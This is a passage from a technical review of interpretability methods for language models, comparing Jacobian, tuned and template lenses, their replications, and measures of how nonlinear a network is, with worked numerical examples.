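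Gurnee and colleagues use the lens without a constant term, so predicting y with Ah adds |E[y] − Aμ|² to the error.

A gap in a direction in which the activations don't vary adds nothing to the weighted error, however large it is, but it can still matter for editing. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) divides the Jacobian into directions along the curved surface on which activations lie and directions that leave it. A regression gives little or no information about directions that leave the surface, while the Jacobian describes how the model responds to a small push in any direction.

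### Correlation between token positions

The output depends on both h and the activations at other token positions, which are correlated with h because they come from the same text. This correlation can also make a fitted map differ from an averaged Jacobian, even without curvature or non-Gaussian activations.

Let c stand for the activations at the other positions in the same layer, and suppose that the rest of the network is perfectly linear, with y = Ah + Bc. The Jacobian with respect to h is A everywhere, so the averaged Jacobian is A too. Regressing y on h alone gives

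W = A + B Cov(c, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The extra term attributes to h some effects that c causes. For example, let y = 0.2h + 0.8c, where h and c are scalars with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The regression slope of y on h is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This slope predicts y from h better than a slope of 0.2 does, with an R² of 0.43 compared with 0.24. But an edit that raises h by 1 leaves c unchanged, so it raises y by 0.2, a third of what the regression slope implies.

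The last layer is an extreme case because no computation remains after it. Changing the vector at one position there doesn't affect the final vector at any later position, so the Jacobian between them is exactly zero. But if the text is about football, both vectors probably favour football words, and a regression from one to the other will show a clear relationship.

The gap formula from Yan and colleagues omits this effect because it treats the output as a function of h alone, so the two matrices can differ even where the formula gives a gap of zero.

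Such correlations could make a fitted map predict the answer early. In the planet prompt, the clues that identify Mars are at earlier positions, and later attention layers can move that information to the last position. If the activation at the last position is correlated with those clues, a fitted map can use the correlation to predict "red" before the information arrives. No experiment has yet measured how much of the tuned lens's behaviour this explains.

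### What averaging keeps

The Jacobian for a single prompt might also lead from "Mars" to "red", if the later layers are already set up to look up a colour. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* argues that a Jacobian avoids skipping ahead because an infinitesimal change in a concept doesn't set off further processing of it. This is only part of the explanation, since a Jacobian does include processing that is already switched on. The rest is that the path from "Mars" to "red" contributes little to the average, because few of the 1,000 sequences require the colour of a planet. A tendency to mention Mars in later text can appear in many more contexts.

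Averaging can also remove strong effects. For example, rotations by 90 and −90 degrees each preserve the length of every vector, but their average is the zero matrix. Ostrow and colleagues compared averaged and individual Jacobians in four open language models and found that the singular values of the two differed markedly.

They show that the size of the averaged response to a direction v is a product of three factors:

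|Jv| = a × ρ_lag × ρ_context

Here a is the average size of the response over contexts and distances between positions. The factor ρ_lag is 1 if the responses at different later positions point the same way, and lower if they partly cancel. The factor ρ_context measures the same agreement across contexts. A direction with a response of size 10 that reverses in half of all contexts has an averaged response of zero, which is smaller than that of a direction with a constant response of size 1.

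Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that predicted the output of a process with three hidden variables. In one experiment, the variables differed only in how long they tended to keep their values. The averaged Jacobian ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. In the larger open models, the averaged Jacobian's leading directions scored higher than random ones on all three factors.

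These factors don't depend on how much the activations vary along v. A direction can therefore be very important in the Jacobian lens while explaining almost none of the activations' variance. Gurnee and colleagues found that the few lens directions active at a given position together account for at most 10% of that variance.

### Other differences between the lenses

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ in several ways. The tuned lens is trained to match next-token probabilities at the current position only, and it includes a constant. The Jacobian lens has no training objective or constant, and it also covers later positions, so we can't credit its better results entirely to its use of derivatives. A fairer test would use least squares to fit a matrix, without a constant, that predicts the average of the current and later final vectors on the same texts, and then look for the same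 intermediate concepts.

The choice of positions seems to matter. Gurnee and colleagues tried versions of the Jacobian lens that covered only the current position or only later ones, and found fairly consistent results. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* interprets the same results differently. Because the versions limited to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly, it attributes most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens to later positions. The intermediate concept is often an unlikely next word but a likely word somewhere in the following text.

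Yan and colleagues built lenses for Qwen3-8B from 200 texts, keeping only some of the Jacobians. They then counted the combinations of layer and position in which a known concept was among the top ten tokens.

| Jacobians in the average | Mean of six tasks | Multi-step facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| The 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 |
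| Different positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 |

For multi-step facts, leaving out the same-position Jacobians did not lower the count, while leaving out all the others lowered it by a fifth. This supports the review's explanation for that task, but the average over all six tasks fell further without the same-position Jacobians than without the others. Keeping only the largest Jacobians raised the average, mostly because of the multilingual and arithmetic prompts.

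Another variant from Gurnee and colleagues holds the attention pattern fixed, so changing an activation can affect what information moves between positions but not how much they attend to each other. Fixing the pattern sometimes increased the causal effect of the lens's directions, which suggests that an exact derivative is not always the best basis for an edit.

### The template lens

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can show a word such as "blackmail" only as fragments. Gurnee and colleagues therefore developed the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they had Claude write short passages on varied topics that end just before w would naturally appear. They averaged the activations at the ends of these passages to get μ_w, and computed

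t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over the passages for all words, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The score for w measures how well an activation matches t_w.

This is a fitted map. Let g be 1 when the next word is w and 0 otherwise. The covariance of g with the activation is P(w)(μ_w − μ), where P(w) is the share of passages that lead to w. Apart from λ, the regression slope for predicting g is P(w)t_w. If the activations were Gaussian and nothing else affected the probability of w, this slope would equal the average derivative of that probability, by Stein's lemma. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason to expect similar results from the template and Jacobian lenses, but they note that neither condition holds exactly.

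The two lenses gave similar results for single-token concepts. For words that span several tokens, the Jacobian lens became much worse, but the template lens did not. The template lens's directions could also be used to change the model's answers. The model identified the composer of *Swan Lake* as Russian, but answered "German" after the researchers swapped the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven.

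Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. Both are fitted maps, and this fault is much less evident in the Jacobian lens, which suggests that it comes from fitting to correlations. But the successful swaps show that a fitted direction can have the intended causal effect. This may be because the passages are varied, which makes a word's template less likely to pick up the topics that usually accompany the word.

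### Reviews and replications

The Anthropic report received some outside scrutiny before publication. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that it changed partly in response to their queries. Anthropic also invited *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which accepts that the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens. The review predicts that the lens will be useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them, and warns of false positives.

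The review includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 texts. The results for multilingual prompts and typing errors replicated, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. On multi-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the direction for "France" may work only because it resembles the one for "Paris". The reviewer suspects that the facts were too easy, and points out that Gurnee and colleagues found the opposite in Claude's middle layers, where swapping the intermediate concept worked much better.

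*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two much smaller models, measuring how well each recovered the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is consistent with the original work, in which the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the next token.

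The Jacobian lens also did worse in a test on tokens up to five places ahead, and in GPT-2 medium its disadvantage was larger for more distant tokens. This result is more of a challenge to the lens, because the lens includes effects on later text. However, neither test looked for known intermediate concepts. The replication's author notes that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and that the models are small. The author also used at most 150 sequences, but the ten-prompt result suggests that this was enough.

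The same work shows how a next-token test can mislead. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries of J made the Jacobian lens win in 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts, all of them generic filler. Common tokens score well on such a test whether or not the lens extracts anything from the activation.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, had more success with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the smallest model, the Jacobian lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 and "Paris" near the top between layers 7 and 13, while the logit lens did not show "Paris" until about layer 22. The Jacobian lens can therefore also show a final answer many layers before the output. Unlike the tuned lens in the planet example, it showed the intermediate step,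 "France", first.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement with GPT-2. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens matched the model's next token at least as often as the Jacobian lens did, but at layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens matched it 11% of the time and the logit lens 3%. The type of model also matters. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that reuse their layers, prompting them to think of a sport without naming it. In one model, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer where the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word, though weakly.

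*JLence* also found limits to the lens's directions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency together. But in Gemma 2 9B, the same swap also changed the answer for Germany's capital to Beijing, so the "France" direction evidently contained something common to European countries. Removing the 40 leading directions of the averaged Jacobian from that model reduced its multi-step reasoning by 36%, compared with 32% for removing random directions.

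## Measuring how far a network is from linear

It helps to know how nonlinear a network is before relying on a matrix that summarises it. Two natural measures are the R² of the global linear fit and how much the Jacobian changes between inputs. A linear function has an R² of 1 and a constant Jacobian, but a nonlinear function can be close to linear by one measure and far from linear by the other.

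### The linearity score

*Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025) defines the linearity score λ(f) of a single-output network as the R² of its global linear fit, including a constant term. Eshbaugh trained small ReLU networks on four tasks: fitting a noisy version of the curve x sin(x) for x between −4 and 4, and predicting medical insurance costs, concrete strength and Californian house prices. The table compares each network with its linear fit and with a linear model fitted directly to the correct answers.

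| Task | R² of network on task | R² of direct line on task | R² of fit to network on task | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sin(x) | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Insurance | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concrete | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Housing | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The linear fit to the insurance network reproduces 92% of the variance of its outputs but does no better on the task than ordinary regression. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage comes from the part of its outputs that the linear fit does not capture. This is to be expected, because the global fit to a well-trained network is close to the optimal linear solution.

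The same reasoning nearly determines the score. If a network returns the average correct answer for each input, then

R² of direct line = λ(f) × R² of network

Dividing the table's second column of numbers by the first gives predicted scores of 0.90, 0.69 and 0.73 for the three real datasets, within about 0.03 of the measured scores. The linearity score of a good network therefore depends mostly on its task.

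The score also depends heavily on the range of inputs. For x sin(x), it is near zero because the curve, like x², is symmetric about zero. For inputs spread evenly between 2 and 4, the same curve would score 0.96. Eshbaugh attributes the near-zero score to a lack of locally linear regions, but the curve is smooth, so a line fits it well near any point.

### A small part that matters

Suppose a network rates how urgently patients need care, and its output has a variance of 1. A linear function of the input explains 0.99 of that variance. The remaining 0.01 comes from a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, which the network can detect but no linear function can. If the condition raises the rating by h, it contributes a variance of 0.001 × 0.999 × h², so h is about 3.2. The network therefore raises these patients' ratings by more than three standard deviations, while the linear fit, despite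 its R² of 0.99, hardly raises them at all.

A few directions with little variance can matter as much as a few inputs. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the highest-variance directions of GPT-2's activations in its middle layers and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. A perplexity of 47 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. Keeping about 99% of the variance raised perplexity from 47 to 524, and keeping 99.9% still raised it to 145.

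### Replacing transformer layers with fitted matrices

A stricter test of a linear fit is to replace the original computation in the network with it. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted a matrix and a constant to each of the 36 MLP layers in three small language models. On held-out text, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.996. The table shows what happened when Whipp replaced some of these layers with their linear fits, one at a time.

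| MLP layer | R² | Median R² of individual outputs | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first | 0.79 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, second | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, first | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52 |
| llama-160m, first | 0.96 | 0.68 | 76 |

The layer with the highest R² in the table did the most damage when replaced. Whipp suggests that these models are very sensitive to small errors in early layers. The third column shows that a few outputs with huge variance can also dominate R², because it pools the variance of all 768 outputs. In GPT-2's third MLP layer, R² is 0.996 but the median output has an R² of only 0.16.

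A low R² can also be misleading. In the larger TinyLlama, the linear fits to two layers had an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07, yet replacing either layer with its fit raised perplexity by just 3 to 5, from about 20.

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function, but their second MLP layers have R² values of 0.95 and 0.45. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than set by the architecture. However, Pythia, unlike GPT-2, runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, which Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, considers a likely cause of similar differences.

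Balogh replaced single MLP layers in six models. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%, while in Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer raised it by 513%. The effect also varied greatly between tokens. Replacing a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium raised the loss by a median of 0.003, but by at least 0.45 for 5% of tokens, which cuts the probability of the correct token by a third or more. This resembles the rare condition in the patient example, except that the affected tokens are hard to identify. Balogh listed 221 tokens with a high average increase in loss, but of those that reappeared in other Wikipedia articles, only about a third still had a high average increase.

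Balogh also replaced four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium with matrices and retrained the rest, which lowered perplexity by 13.5%. Balogh concluded that the original nonlinear layers had been harmful, but similar retraining of the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%. A version that could mix the matrices with the original layers lowered it by 17.3%. These results suggest that the model can do without much of the nonlinearity in those layers, but not that the nonlinearity does harm.

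A network can also score well after a layer is replaced because that layer had little effect on its performance. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) compared networks whose attention layers were replaced with networks whose attention layers were deleted, using average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model and layers changed | Original | Linear replacement | Deletion |
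|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 8 of 32 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 16 of 32 | 70.2 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 54 of 80 | 76.0 | 65.4 | 48.3 |

Replacing eight layers with matrices keeps almost the full score, but deleting eight layers does too, so this is weak evidence that the layers are linear. The matrices help much more when more layers are replaced. They still can't fully reproduce an attention layer, because each matrix acts on one token position at a time, without information from the others.

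Linear fits that work when one block is replaced can fail when several are. Salfati replaced the last block of Mistral 7B, an attention layer and an MLP layer, with a linear fit, and perplexity rose by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, and the R² of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Each replacement changes the inputs to later blocks, so those inputs no longer come from the distribution on which the later fits worked.

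*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a single matrix to a whole run of blocks. Removing a quarter of the blocks in Llama 3 8B this way lowered its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 0.70 to 0.63, so the model kept about 90% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score about 0.38 on these multiple-choice tests, so it kept about 80% of its accuracy above chance. Perplexity on another test rose from 3.1 to between 16 and 21, depending on the fitting method. A least-squares fit to ordinary web text kept only 80% of the accuracy, compared with 90% for a fit to instructions and answers.

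### The spread of Jacobians

In *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure nonlinearity by how much the Jacobian varies. They used brain scans of four people looking at photographs. A pretrained image model, CLIP, turned each photograph into 768 features. A four-layer ReLU network then learned to use those features to predict the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. As a control, they trained the same network without the ReLUs, which makes it linear.

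The two networks predicted the scans about equally well. Across voxels, their R² values had a correlation of at least 0.82 in every visual area of the first person. Gao and colleagues therefore looked at derivatives instead. For each of 1,000 test images, they computed the Jacobian J and its distance from the averaged Jacobian:

dᵢ = sum over the 768 features of |Jᵢ − E[J]|

Their measure for a voxel is the standard deviation of dᵢ across images. It is zero for the linear control.

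The spread was smallest in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, larger in the intermediate areas V2 to V4, and largest in areas that respond to scenes, faces and bodies. Averaging the published figures over 43 groups of images gives a squared deviation of about 0.014 in V1, 0.017 in V4, 0.020 in a scene area, 0.030 in a face area and 0.031 in a body area. The standard deviation in the body area is about 1.5 times that in V1. There were exceptions to this ordering, including one person whose second face area had a lower value than the early visual areas. Outdoor scenes produced more variation in scene areas, and pictures of people produced more in face and body areas.

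These results describe the step from CLIP's features to the scan, and CLIP itself is highly nonlinear. A low value in V1 could mean that CLIP's features already contain the nonlinearity needed to predict V1's responses. The scanner also measures blood oxygen, which is not strictly proportional to neural activity. In addition, voxels with stronger predicted responses have larger derivatives and so a larger spread. Gao and colleagues tested a rescaled version of the measure that should reduce this effect, and it had a correlation of 0.95 with the original.

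The measure can also be 0 for a function that isn't linear, because it uses the standard deviation of the distances instead of their average size. If the inputs are symmetric about zero, the absolute value of x has a slope of −1 for half of them and 1 for the other half. The mean slope is 0, so every distance is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, the same as for a straight line. Taking the root mean square of the distances would avoid this.

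### A rapid ripple

Since the linear and nonlinear networks predicted the scans about equally well, some of the variation in the Jacobians may have little effect on the output. An extreme example is

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x)

Suppose a network computes f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x). For Gaussian inputs with variance 1, the sine term adds only 0.00005 to the variance of the output, so the line f(x) ≈ x has an R² of 0.99995. But the slope of f is 1 + cos(100x), which ranges from 0 to 2. The tangent line at x = 0 has slope 2 and an R² of about 0.

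| Change in x from 0 | Actual change in f | Predicted by slope at 0 | Predicted by global fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.03 | 0.031 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 1 |

Whether the function counts as nearly linear depends on the size of the changes that matter. The global fit predicts typical outputs very well, but its estimate of the effect of a 0.001 change is off by half.

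An earlier measure combines the Jacobians with the variances of the input and output. Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, define

NLC = √( E[trace(J Cov(x) Jᵀ)] / trace(Cov(f(x))) )

The nonlinearity coefficient compares how much a network's output would vary if its local slopes held everywhere with how much it actually varies. It equals 1 for a linear function. In tests of 750 randomly chosen network designs, those with a coefficient between about 1 and 3 before training reached the lowest test errors.

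For Gaussian inputs, the coefficient has a simple connection to the other two measures. The global fit is then the averaged Jacobian, so splitting J into its mean and its departure from the mean gives

NLC² = R² + E[trace((J − E[J]) Cov(x) (J − E[J])ᵀ)] / trace(Cov(f(x)))

The last term is a spread of Jacobians that gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary more. These are the values for three functions, with Gaussian inputs of variance 1:

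| Function | R² | Spread as Gao and colleagues define it | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x + 0.01 sin(100x) | 0.99995 | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Absolute value of x | 0 | 0 | 1.66 |

The coefficient detects both nonlinear functions, but it doesn't show whether the nonlinearity is a fine ripple or a large bend.

### Checking a linear summary

A few direct tests give more information than any single score:

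1. **Hold out data.** A regression with 4,096 inputs and 8,192 examples, the sizes in Salfati's Mistral experiment, has an R² of about 0.5 on its own training data even if the outputs are pure noise, unless it uses regularisation. Solve the regression directly where possible. Whipp found that 3,000 steps of gradient training gave an R² of 0.25 on a layer where the exact solution scored 0.95.
2. **Report R² by input size**, and separately for any rare class or output that matters. For the saturating unit with inputs of standard deviation 3, the global line has an R² of 0.80 overall but only 0.53 on very small inputs.
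3. **Scale one input up and down** around the expansion point and plot the gain, as in the contrast sweep for vision networks. Constant gain is not enough, since a ReLU network without biases has it too. Adding two inputs is a further test. A ReLU returns 1 for an input of 1 and 0 for an input of −1, but it returns 0 for their sum.
4. **Compare predicted and actual changes** for the kinds and sizes of edit that the matrix has to predict. Report errors in size and direction separately, and include a simple baseline, such as predicting no change or deleting the layer.
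5. **Repeat at several expansion points** taken from real data. The linear regions of a ReLU network can be tiny, so what matters is how far the prediction stays accurate, and whether that distance is similar from one point to the next.
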